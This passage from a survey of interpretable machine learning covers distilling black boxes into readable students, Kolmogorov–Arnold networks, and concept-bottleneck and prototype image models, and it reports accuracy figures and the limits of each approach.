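| Florida rearrests | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |

Pruning makes the tree small enough for a patient person to read, but the tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest exactly. These forests also had only ten trees, each at most three questions deep. The problem is NP-hard, and so is just checking that a tree matches a forest everywhere, which means that no known method solves every case of either task efficiently.

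On two of these datasets, copying a forest seems to have gained nothing over a good direct search for a readable model. The CORELS rule lists did about as well on the same Florida records, as did a small tree fitted directly to the FICO data.

Access to a teacher's internal workings may make it easier to find a readable student. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning such a tree from data or by querying a model. The result assumes that the network's internal representation already encodes the paths of a suitable tree linearly, which may not be true of a real network.

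### Students of tabular foundation models

Foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are attractive teachers because they are so accurate on small tables. But they read the labeled rows as context, so when asked to predict the label of one of those rows, they can copy it. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, found that such a teacher gave the correct class a probability above 99.9%, so the student could learn nothing from it beyond the original label. To prevent this, they split the data into five parts and had the teacher label each part using only the other four as context.

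Their students were boosted ensembles of up to 300 trees, which nobody can follow, but the results are still a useful guide to how much a student can gain from a teacher. Across 153 tables, TabICLv2 had an average AUC of 0.908. XGBoost averaged 0.872 when fitted directly and 0.882 as TabICLv2's student, closing a little over a quarter of the gap. A small tree is much more restricted, so its AUC will probably be further from the teacher's.

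The paper reports this as keeping 96.5% of the teacher's AUC, measured against the best teacher on each table. That percentage makes the result look better than it is, because random guessing would keep about 55%. The directly fitted models also used fixed settings, so tuning them might have reduced the students' lead. On a table of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, the student scored only 0.950, compared with 0.972 for the teacher and 0.978 for the boosted-tree program CatBoost.

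The same team's health study, *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), gives a better sense of what a readable model might lose. On 16 tables with yes/no outcomes, TabPFN-2.6 had an average AUC of 0.870 and its boosted-tree student 0.862. Plain logistic regression, with no teacher, scored 0.857, slightly higher than both boosted-tree programs fitted directly, which left little room for a teacher to improve the results.

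*MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) compares small decision trees on 64 tasks with 100 to 1,000 training rows. Every tree applies at most five tests per case. One method fits trees to TabPFN-2.6's outputs. MotherTree itself is a transformer trained on artificial tables, and it does not use the teacher's labels. It takes the rows of a new table and outputs a finished tree, which then works without the transformer.

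With 100 rows, MotherTree's average AUC exceeded that of a method that fits the same form of tree from scratch by gradient descent, by 0.069 on one benchmark and 0.077 on another. This supports the idea that learning from other tables can improve a small tree when data is scarce. But Wang and Johansson describe MotherTree as competitive with distilled, greedy and optimal trees, not as clearly better. None of these comparisons suggests that a small tree can achieve most of a foundation model's advantage.

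### Inputs, size and stability

A student learns its teacher's behavior only on the inputs the analyst chooses, so one that matches its teacher on last year's borrowers may differ from it on next year's. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) points out that the original born-again tree problem included a probability distribution over the inputs, and the goal was to find the tree that best represents the ensemble under that distribution.

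New, unlabeled cases are the best data for training the student if there are enough of them. Ba and Caruana warn against relying on the teacher's own training cases, which it may have overfitted. Artificial cases are easy to make but can be unrealistic. TREPAN draws each feature separately, subject to the earlier answers in the tree, so it could generate a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* uses a neural network to generate inputs that resemble the real data. It reports that students trained with these inputs did much better on both images and tables than students trained on the training cases alone.

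The analyst also has to decide how much to trust the teacher's probabilities over the true labels. In one test in *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna and colleagues trained small neural networks as students on five tables. The students' AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.863 when the researchers fitted them to the true labels instead of the teacher's probabilities and used the teacher only to weight each case. Five tables is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to try both approaches.

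A student's agreement with its teacher, or fidelity, almost always improves as the student grows, so it is a poor guide to how large the student should be. If the student will make the decisions, the analyst can fit several sizes, up to the largest its readers can manage, and compare their accuracy on true outcomes in the validation set. This also reduces the loss of accuracy that Rudin and colleagues expect when a simple model copies a black box, because the student only has to copy the parts of the teacher that help predict new cases.

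To check whether a student's structure can be trusted, an analyst can repeat the whole procedure on new samples of the data and compare the resulting students. Their structures may differ even when their accuracy is nearly the same. When Jia and colleagues chose eight feature combinations for an additive model using 400 samples instead of 500, only 75% of the choices stayed the same on average, although the number of samples had little effect on how well the models predicted.

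### Students that only describe their teachers

An organization can deploy the student or use it to explain a black box that stays in service, and *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) lists both uses. The use determines which test matters. A deployed student must be accurate on real outcomes, but low fidelity to the teacher does no harm because the teacher no longer makes decisions, so the fidelity argument against surrogates doesn't apply. If several refitted students use different features but predict equally well, the organization can choose the one its users prefer.

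A student used to explain a black box that is still in use needs fidelity, meaning its predictions should match the black box's. Unstable students are a serious problem because they produce conflicting explanations of the same model. Accuracy also matters if the purpose is to find the black box's errors.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audited a black box's risk scores by fitting one additive model to the scores and another to the actual outcomes, using the same people and features for both. Where the two models' curves for a feature differ, the score may be giving that feature too much or too little weight. The researchers refitted both models on many splits of the data and drew a 95% confidence interval around each curve to avoid mistaking chance for a real difference.

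They first tried the method on scores with known contents. It recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 in the New York weapon score. For a Chicago police score, they gave the student 16 features, though the police said the score used only eight. The student's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

COMPAS was harder to copy. The additive student had a typical error of 2.0 points on the 1-to-10 COMPAS scale, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 more people with known scores reduced the error only to 1.98, so sample size was not the main obstacle. Tan and colleagues also found that the student tended to make larger errors on people whose outcomes the second model predicted badly. The correlation was weak (0.10 to 0.13), but it suggests that COMPAS uses informative facts missing from ProPublica's records.

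This limits what the COMPAS audit can establish. The two models gave similar weight to prior offenses, but the student of COMPAS assigned Black defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes supported. The additive models allowed for a curved effect of age, so they avoid Rudin's main criticism of ProPublica's regression. But race could still be a proxy for the missing facts. The researchers acknowledge that recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination too. The student's error of two points on a ten-point scale is also too large to treat its curves as the COMPAS formula.

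## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and their claim to both accuracy and readability

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is supposed to be readable without being distilled into a simpler model, because it consists entirely of curves that a person can plot. *KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) introduced the modern version and claimed that it was both more accurate and more interpretable than an ordinary network on small scientific problems. Later tests support the accuracy claim only for a narrow range of problems, and the curves have turned out to be harder to interpret than they look.

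### A curve on every connection

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a number by a learned weight. Each node adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned curve, and the nodes only add. A KAN with no hidden nodes is an additive model with one curve per feature.

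With one hidden node, a KAN can represent the light with two switches, which an additive model can't. The node adds the switch positions, counting 0 for down and 1 for up, and passes the total through a curve that equals 1 at a total of 1 and 0 at totals of 0 and 2. With ten switches, the curve has to zigzag between 0 and 1, but one hidden node is still enough, whereas a tree needs 1,024 leaves.

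KANs can also multiply, using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

One hidden node computes x + y and another computes x − y, using only straight lines. Two parabolas, one upside down, then turn these results into the two terms of the formula, and the output node adds them. For x = 5 and y = 3, the terms are 16 and −1, which gives 15.

### What the theorem does and doesn't guarantee

The design comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. For any continuous function f of n variables on a bounded domain, there are continuous one-variable functions φ and Φ such that

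f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. With two inputs, this means five hidden nodes, ten inner curves and five outer ones.

The theorem says only that the curves exist. They may be jagged at every scale, even fractal, and a program may have no practical way to learn such curves from data. For this reason, many researchers had dismissed the theorem as useless for machine learning. Liu and colleagues added more layers and assumed that most functions in science are smooth and built up from simple steps. Their example is

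exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

which a KAN with three layers of curves can represent smoothly, though one with two layers may not be able to. No theorem guarantees that a given problem has a smooth version at any particular depth.

Liu and colleagues store each curve as a cubic spline over a grid of intervals. They proved that when a smooth version of the representation exists, doubling the number of intervals can cut the error bound by a factor of 16, however many inputs there are. In their test on a two-input formula, doubling the intervals cut the typical error by a factor of about 8.

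A KAN learns a curve for each connection, which takes more parameters than a single weight. A cubic spline with five intervals has eight coefficients, so 100 connections need 800 parameters, compared with 100 weights in an ordinary network. The official software also adds scaling factors. The formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) give a layer with ten inputs and ten outputs 1,110 parameters as a KAN and 110 as an ordinary layer. The KAN layer also needs about 262 arithmetic operations per connection instead of two. A KAN must therefore be much smaller than an ordinary network to use the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation.

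### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues mostly tested KANs on problems with a known formula. On five formulas that they knew a smooth KAN could represent, error fell much faster with size for KANs than for ordinary networks. KANs also did better on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, many of which oscillate. On equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two kinds of network performed about equally on average.

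The most striking result was on the Poisson equation, a differential equation, where a small KAN had a squared error 100 times lower than an ordinary network's, with about 100 parameters instead of 10,000. Liu and colleagues conceded that the test might be unfair, because the solution was a short formula, which suits a KAN. They also reported that KANs usually took ten times as long to train as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters.

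A team at DeepMind trained a network with about 300,000 parameters to predict a mathematical knot's signature from 17 of its other properties, and it was right 78.0% of the time. In "KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks", a KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6% on the same problem. Soon after the paper came out, a group at Georgia Tech reached 80% with an ordinary network that had only 60 parameters. Evidently the KAN could be so much smaller mostly because the problem didn't need a network as large as DeepMind's.

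### From curves to a formula

To make a trained KAN easier to read, Liu and colleagues shrink it and replace its curves with named functions:

1. The program trains the network with one penalty on the average size of each curve's output and another that favors a few strong curves over many weak ones.
2. It deletes any hidden node whose incoming curves, or outgoing curves, are all close to zero.
3. The user or the program picks a named function f, such as a sine or a logarithm, for each remaining curve, and fits it in the form c·f(ax + b) + d.
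4. The program retrains the numbers a, b, c and d.

Given data from exp(sin(πx) + y²), this procedure reduced the network's five hidden nodes to one and recovered the formula. Sometimes it found a simpler structure than the researchers expected. They thought the relativistic rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), would need five layers, but the pruned network needed two because it transformed each velocity, added the results and transformed the total back. Physicists use the same method and call the transformed velocity "rapidity".

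The results were messier on research problems. One KAN formula for the knots was right 84.0% of the time, but it nested sines and tangents inside exponentials. Mathematicians had found a formula that was a single short fraction and was right 83.1% of the time.

Converting a KAN into a formula can reduce its accuracy. In a problem from quantum physics, a KAN was used to find the boundary between states in which electrons can spread through a material and states in which they stay trapped. It classified 98.4% of cases correctly. Automatic conversion produced a long formula that scored 97.1%, and a simpler one that used only straight lines and parabolas scored 95.4%. The true formula is shorter than either and scores 98.6%, so the loss came from the conversion rather than a need for a complicated model.

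### Tests with equal budgets

Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters, and then with networks that needed the same amount of computation. The table gives the results for equal numbers of parameters:

| Task | Data sets | Which was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 8 | KAN on 7 |
| General machine learning, such as income data | 8 | Ordinary network on 6, KAN on 1, about level on 1 |
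| Images | 8 | Ordinary network on all 8 |
| Audio | 2 | Ordinary network on both |
| Text | 2 | Ordinary network on 1, KAN slightly ahead on 1 |

With equal computation, even the KANs' lead on formulas mostly disappeared. They were ahead on two formulas, behind on one and roughly level on the rest. They also fell behind on text, where they had led slightly.

The researchers then gave the ordinary networks learnable spline curves. These networks matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas, and the same change closed the gap on the machine learning data where a KAN had led. KANs' advantage therefore seems to come from the splines rather than from putting a curve on every connection. Splines gave ordinary networks little benefit on images.

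These scores are a little optimistic, because Yu and colleagues kept each network's best test result during training. This probably helped the KANs more, because they had more combinations of settings to choose from. On the other hand, in the machine learning, audio and text tests, only the ordinary networks had normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a convenient range.

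Yu and colleagues also challenged the claim that KANs avoid forgetting what they learned earlier. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN on five bumps along a line, one at a time, and it learned each without losing the earlier ones. When Yu and colleagues taught networks the digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9, the KANs ended up with 0% accuracy on the first two groups. An ordinary network of the same size as the largest KAN still scored 74% on the first group and 65% on the second.

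### Small samples and tables

Studies of small datasets disagree, probably because they used different kinds of data. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks in which each node's activation function had one trainable parameter. On a three-class 3D-printing task, the ordinary networks had a median accuracy of 91% and the KANs 53%. The KANs ran on default settings with a short, fixed training schedule, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

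*Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, by Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026), found the opposite on 27 physics equations, using networks with matched numbers of parameters. The KANs' average error was 0.163 with 50 samples and 0.060 with 1,000, compared with 0.200 and 0.127 for ordinary networks. On simple simulated control tasks, KANs needed about 40% fewer samples to reach similar performance, but most of their lead had disappeared by the end of training. The ordinary networks had fixed curves, so the study didn't test whether splines at their nodes would have worked as well. Riehl and colleagues also cite KAN-Dreamer, a 2025 project in which replacing the image-processing part of a learning system with a KAN could make the system need more data.

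One promising use of the idea on tables avoids deep networks. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) describes a model that adds up many small units. Each unit sums one curve per input and passes the total through one more curve, so it can combine up to 12 inputs, whereas an EBM normally stops at pairs. On 35 tables with numerical outcomes, the model's error was significantly lower than the EBM's on 21 and higher on 2, and its typical error was 29% lower. On 32 tables with yes/no outcomes, the two were about equal.

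The size of that lead may be overstated, because the EBM ran on its default settings, while the researchers chose among 16 configurations of the new method by cross-validation and had used five of the 35 tables to design it. The new method's readability is easier to measure than a deep KAN's, because the software can split the model exactly into single-feature curves, two-feature surfaces and a remainder. The curves and surfaces accounted for a median of 99.2% of the variation in the model's predictions. On a typical table, a reader could therefore see nearly everything that determines the predictions, but might have to study a great many surfaces.

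### Accurate predictions from the wrong curves

If ordinary networks with splines are as accurate as KANs, readability is the main reason left to choose a KAN. But a KAN can predict well even when its curves look nothing like the true formula.

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) demonstrated this with sin(x)/x. It used a newer type of KAN that can multiply two curves directly, so the obvious answer was sin(x) times 1/x. The standard KAN's predictions were accurate, but neither of its two curves matched a named function.

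The data could not have ruled this out. Multiplying one curve by x + 1 and dividing the other by it leaves every prediction unchanged, and almost any other function that never reaches zero would work too. Additive models have a similar ambiguity when features are correlated, but this ambiguity remains even with a single input and unlimited data. Sums can be ambiguous too. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply, it used 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), which is correct but different from the identity they had in mind.

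Ambiguous curves can still give correct predictions, but a flexible spline can also bend where the true relationship does not. Concrete generally gets stronger as it cures. Bagrow and Bongard's standard KAN accounted for 91.5% of the variation in strength on test data, yet for 63.5% of recipes it predicted that the concrete would weaken noticeably at some point.

### What happens as the network grows

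A small KAN may have few enough curves to study one by one, but the formula that combines them grows much faster than the number of curves. A KAN with five inputs, two hidden layers of five nodes and one output has 25 + 25 + 5 = 55 curves. When its formula is written out in full, the inputs appear 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times, once for every path through the network. Adding a third hidden layer of five nodes increases the number of curves to 80 and the number of input appearances to 625.

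The axes also lose their meaning in deeper layers. A curve in the first layer might show the effect of age, but a curve in the third layer shows the effect of a sum of curves of sums of curves, which has no name. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, warn that a deep KAN written out in symbols can be as opaque as an ordinary network. Even a shallow network is hard to read if it is wide. The concrete model has 13 inputs and one hidden layer, but that layer has 32 nodes, so there are 448 curves to read.

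### Choosing the formulas during training

The standard conversion fits a named function to each curve separately after training. Bagrow and Bongard instead give each connection a dictionary of named functions along with the usual spline. During training, a learned switch turns each entry on or off, and a penalty limits the number of parameters in use. A named function counts as one parameter and a spline as 15, so a spline remains only where it improves the fit enough to outweigh its larger penalty.

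They tested the method on four sets of scientific and engineering data. A curve counts as matched in this table if a formula with at most two terms accounts for at least 99% of its variation:

| Data | Test R², standard KAN | Test R², with dictionary | Parameters, standard | Parameters, with dictionary | Curves matched, standard | Curves matched, with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 450 | 104 | 39% | 84% |
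| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 6,720 | 76 | 62% | 90% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 375 | 37 | 51% | 93% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 450 | 61 | 19% | 56% |

The dictionary made the networks far smaller with little or no loss of accuracy. It also reduced the share of concrete recipes with a predicted weakening from 63.5% to 8.8%. The matching scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the test was for straight lines, parabolas and sines, all of which were in the dictionary. The concrete model also still had 61 active curves, too many for most people to follow as a whole.

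Simpler models sometimes lost more accuracy on problems with exact answers. Bagrow and Bongard fitted ten known formulas with networks of three sizes. Standard KANs had a typical error of at most 1% of the outcome's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 combinations of formula and size, compared with 23 for KANs with the dictionary.

Another repair keeps the standard training but changes how the program picks each formula. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) points out that several functions may fit one curve almost equally well but affect the rest of the network differently. Its program puts each candidate into the network, briefly retrains the whole network, and keeps the candidate with the lowest overall error before moving on to the next curve.

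In tests on ten physics formulas, with varying network sizes and training settings, methods of this kind had the lowest median error on seven, and on one formula the error fell from 9.49 to 0.02. But the search is slow. With 25 candidates per curve and 100 training steps per candidate, converting 30 curves takes 75,000 steps. The scores also measure prediction error, which can be low even if the program has found the wrong formula.

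Faroughi and colleagues restrict the network further. By the end of training, each unit applies one named function to one weighted sum, so there are no splines left to convert. Each unit is simple, but the complete formula can still be long if the network has many units.

### When to try a KAN

A KAN is most worth trying on a problem with a few measured inputs, little noise and a smooth relationship that might follow a short formula. Laboratory measurements and physics simulations often fit this description. For loans or patient records, an EBM is a better starting point, and Cheon and colleagues' boosted units are worth testing if combinations of three or more features seem to matter. Yu and colleagues' results give no reason to use KANs for images or audio, and little reason to use them for text.

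The comparison should include an ordinary network with learnable splines, given the same number of parameters and computing time. If the aim is a formula, it should also include symbolic regression, which searches for one directly. Liu and colleagues consider symbolic regression brittle because it often returns nothing useful when it fails, whereas a KAN still produces curves that people can inspect.

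Anyone relying on the formula should score it on held-out data after the conversion, since the original network's accuracy doesn't carry over. Retraining from several random starting points shows whether the process produces the same formula each time. It also helps to check the formula against known facts, such as concrete gaining strength with age, and to try inputs slightly outside the training range, where a curve that fits well may suddenly turn the wrong way.

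## Image recognition with concepts and prototypes

Interpretable models that work directly on pixels do badly even on handwritten digits. Breiman's single decision tree misclassified 17.1% of them, while Frosst and Hinton's deep network misclassified 0.8% of a different set of digits. Photographs are harder still, because a single pixel gives little information without the pixels around it.

Interpretable image models process the pixels with a deep network and constrain the last steps before the answer so that a person can follow them. The network itself remains a black box.

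### From image to concepts to label

In a concept bottleneck model, a network g turns the image x into scores for named concepts, such as "red wing" or "curved beak". A second model f sees only those scores and predicts the label:

prediction = f(g(x))

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks and compared three ways to train the two parts:

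- Independent training fits g to people's concept annotations, and separately fits f to the same annotations.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that helps it get the label right.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested its models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 records of knee X-rays. The knee task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs.

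| Model | Birds misidentified | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network, labels only | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard network, also trained to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. Radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade, so the concepts contained most of what the model needed. On the bird task, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and 3.7 points higher than that of the network that also learned from the concept annotations. Koh and colleagues called the bottleneck models comparable to standard networks, which somewhat overstates their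 accuracy on the bird task.

Bottlenecks were more accurate than the standard network when the backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each species onto one type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

A bottleneck also lets a person correct a wrong concept score and see the new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true annotations. Correcting two signs per X-ray cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with a very small λ, correcting its concepts slightly increased the error, because its f had learned to predict from the network's distorted version of "bone spur" rather than the true value.

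Independent training gave the most accurate grades once all ten signs were correct, but slightly less accurate ones before any correction, so the choice of training method depends on whether users will make corrections. In the knee task, f was also a small neural network, so a doctor could change a sign and see how the grade changed but could not work out the grade by hand. A linear f was about as accurate, but corrections helped it less, and the researchers could not explain why.

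### Concepts written by a language model

Few image collections come with concept annotations, so newer systems ask a language model for phrases that describe each category. They then score each phrase against the image using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, and the score measures how similar the lists are. A final layer gives each phrase a weight for each category.

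The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The fairest baseline is a linear probe, which puts a linear classifier on the same deep network without concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) compared three designs with this baseline. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) limited each category to about 30 concepts.

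| Deep network | Interpretable version | Accuracy | Unconstrained accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (Zhang and colleagues) | Label-free CBM, 4,589 phrases | 75.5% | 79.7% | 4.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (Zhang and colleagues) | Post-hoc CBM, 4,589 phrases | 72.0% | 79.7% | 7.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (Zhang and colleagues) | DCBM, 2,048 concepts found in image crops | 69.8% | 79.7% | 9.9 points |
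| CLIP ViT-L/14 (Du and colleagues) | Flexible CBM | 80.6% | 84.1% | 3.5 points |
| ResNet-50 (Du and colleagues) | Flexible CBM | 66.3% | 73.1% | 6.8 points |

Du and colleagues describe their unconstrained baseline as a layer on top of the concept scores, so it may differ from the plain network. Still, every bottleneck in the table lost accuracy, and many users would consider even the smallest loss too large to count as matching accuracy.

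On easier tasks the gap can almost disappear. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used a stronger network on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and their best bottleneck scored 96.1%, against 96.6% for the linear probe. On full ImageNet, the same approach reached 81.6%, below the 84.0% they cite for an earlier system called LaBo. With an older network on photographs of places, the bottleneck scored only 35.4%, against 47.3% for the probe.

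Some designs do without named concepts. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) defines each bird species by five equally weighted features from a shared set of 50. In a smaller version, two species of cowbird differ in a single feature, which responds to a red eye. If the eye is hard to see, the model can return a group of similar black birds instead of a single species. The researchers report keeping 99% of the black box's accuracy, so a network that is 80% accurate would lose 0.8 points. However, users have to work out from heat maps what each feature detects.

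### Prototypes from the training images

A prototype network justifies its answer by pointing to similar parts of training images. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, came from Rudin's group and works in four steps:

1. A deep network divides the photograph into a grid and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. The model stores several prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a training photograph.
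3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest patch in the new photograph and turns the distance into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds them up for each species. The highest total wins.

A user can see that the bird's head matched the head in a particular training photograph, and how much that match added to the total.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) compares several such networks on the bird photographs. It also reports their purity, which is roughly the share of a prototype's best matches that show the same body part:

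| Prototype network | Accuracy | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 |

Koh and colleagues' standard network classified 82.5% of the birds correctly. It used a different architecture, so the comparison is rough, but prototypes may reduce accuracy only a little on this task. On ImageNet, *AtomEx* (2026) reports that a related method, InfoDisent, lowered one network's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.2%.

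Low purity is a more serious problem. ProtoTree is more accurate than ProtoPNet, but most of a typical prototype's best matches show different body parts. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often could not predict which patches a prototype network would treat as similar. Training rewards the network for separating species, so the similarity it learns may not match what people see. The explanation accurately reports which patches matched, but a user may be wrong about what they have in common.

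*Personalized Interpretability* proposes fixing a confused prototype by splitting it in two. In one example, a prototype that had matched both heads and wings became one for each. Splitting ten prototypes raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without lowering the model's accuracy. The network tested was newer and already much purer than the four in the table, so the result does not show that splitting would work for ProtoTree.

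### Networks that reduce to one weighted sum

B-cos networks make the whole calculation easier to summarize instead of adding a readable last step. An ordinary unit's weighted sum, w · x, equals the length of the weights w times the length of the inputs x times cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the B-cos version, which fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

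output = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|^B × sign(cos θ)

With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces 0.25‖x‖ instead of 0.5‖x‖, while an input aligned with the weights still produces ‖x‖. A unit can respond strongly only to patterns that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights to look like the patterns that matter.

The same formula can also be written as

output = |cos θ|^(B−1) × (w · x)

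For any one image, the first factor is a fixed number, so each unit computes a weighted sum. Weighted sums of weighted sums are also weighted sums, so the whole stack of layers reduces to one weight per input value. Multiplying each weight by its input gives contributions that add up exactly to the category's score. The values in a gradient-based saliency map are not guaranteed to do so.

However, the weights change from one image to the next, and the summary doesn't show why the network arrived at these weights or label anything in the picture. Gao and colleagues list less expressive models and less efficient training as the main drawbacks of this family of designs.

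The four designs reveal different things:

| Design | What a user can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | The score for each concept and, if f is linear, its weight | How the network arrived at the score |
| A few shared features (CHiQPM) | Which features define each category and where they appear in the image | Exactly what an unnamed feature detects |
| Prototype network | Which patches matched and how much each match counted | Why the network treats two patches as similar |
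| B-cos network | How much each pixel contributed to the score | Why the network used those weights for this image |

### Does the accuracy come from the concepts?

Critics suspect that concept bottleneck models recover accuracy by giving up interpretability. A score labeled "curved beak" may also carry other information about the species, a problem called leakage, so a user who reads the score may learn little about why the model gave its answer.

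Tapli and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters. A linear bottleneck was still more than 85% accurate on the 100 ImageNet categories, and about as accurate with vocabulary from Roman law.

A bottleneck can preserve all the information in a network's description of an image even when its concepts are nonsense. Suppose the network describes an image with two numbers, a and b, and one nonsense concept scores a + b while another scores a − b. The final layer can recover a by adding half of each score, and b by subtracting half the second score from half the first. The label-free bottleneck that scored 75.5% on ImageNet computed 4,589 concept scores from just 512 numbers. Its 4.2-point loss may therefore come mostly from restrictions on the final layer, and is weak evidence of whether the phrases describe the images well enough.

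Tapli and colleagues' repair adds a non-linear step before the concepts and trains the network to reproduce the scores of an image-and-text model. With the repair, accuracy was 85.5% with sensible concepts and about 25 points lower with nonsense ones. The nonsense version must therefore still have been right about 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 1% of the time. The repair reduced leakage but did not come close to stopping it. It also left the bottleneck 5.8 points behind the linear probe, even with the probe as its teacher.

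*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough audit, tests how well species can be identified from the annotated attributes of the bird photographs alone. Classifiers given the true annotations for each photograph were right at most 37.5% of the time, while concept models regularly score above 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy and a network may detect shades of color that a yes/no label misses. Still, the named attributes don't seem to account for the reported accuracy.

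Part of the explanation is how researchers prepare the data. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, based on a majority vote. These labels differ from the annotations of individual photographs about 18% of the time, for instance when a bird's legs are out of view. A network can get all the labels right by recognizing the species first and then filling in its usual attributes, which is the reverse of the order the model appears to follow.

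Saralajew and colleagues then tested the models in three ways:

- They tried to predict the species from the displayed concept scores alone. The concept embedding model, a popular design that stores a list of numbers behind each score, was 76.9% accurate, but its displayed scores supported only 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the gap grew to 15 points. An ordinary joint bottleneck had a smaller gap of 3.6 points.
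- They limited how much of the photograph could affect each score. When a score could draw on the whole bird, the scores together identified 72% of the species. When it could use only a patch 33 pixels wide, they identified 43%, close to what the true annotations support.
- They blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area had about half that effect. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

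Even with small patches, concept scores did not always depend on the body parts they were meant to describe. With the majority-vote labels, scores for the body, wings and tail often responded to the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species. Labels for individual photographs reduced this problem. Joint training raised the small-patch model's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

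Some designs add a side channel that carries unnamed numbers from the image to the final prediction alongside the concepts, which helps when the list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues warned that users then can't cleanly correct one concept, because the side channel may carry information about it too. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tests for this by setting concepts to their true values, then to false ones, and by separately disrupting the side channel. If false concepts barely change the answer, the model is mostly relying on the side channel. One fix is to train the side channel to contain as little information about the named concepts as possible.

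Not all leakage is harmful. Saralajew and colleagues accept that a model with an incomplete set of concepts may need extra information to be accurate, but they want researchers to find out where that information comes from before crediting the concepts with the accuracy. Even useful leakage is a problem for a doctor who plans to correct concept scores, because a corrected score may no longer mean what the model learned it to mean.

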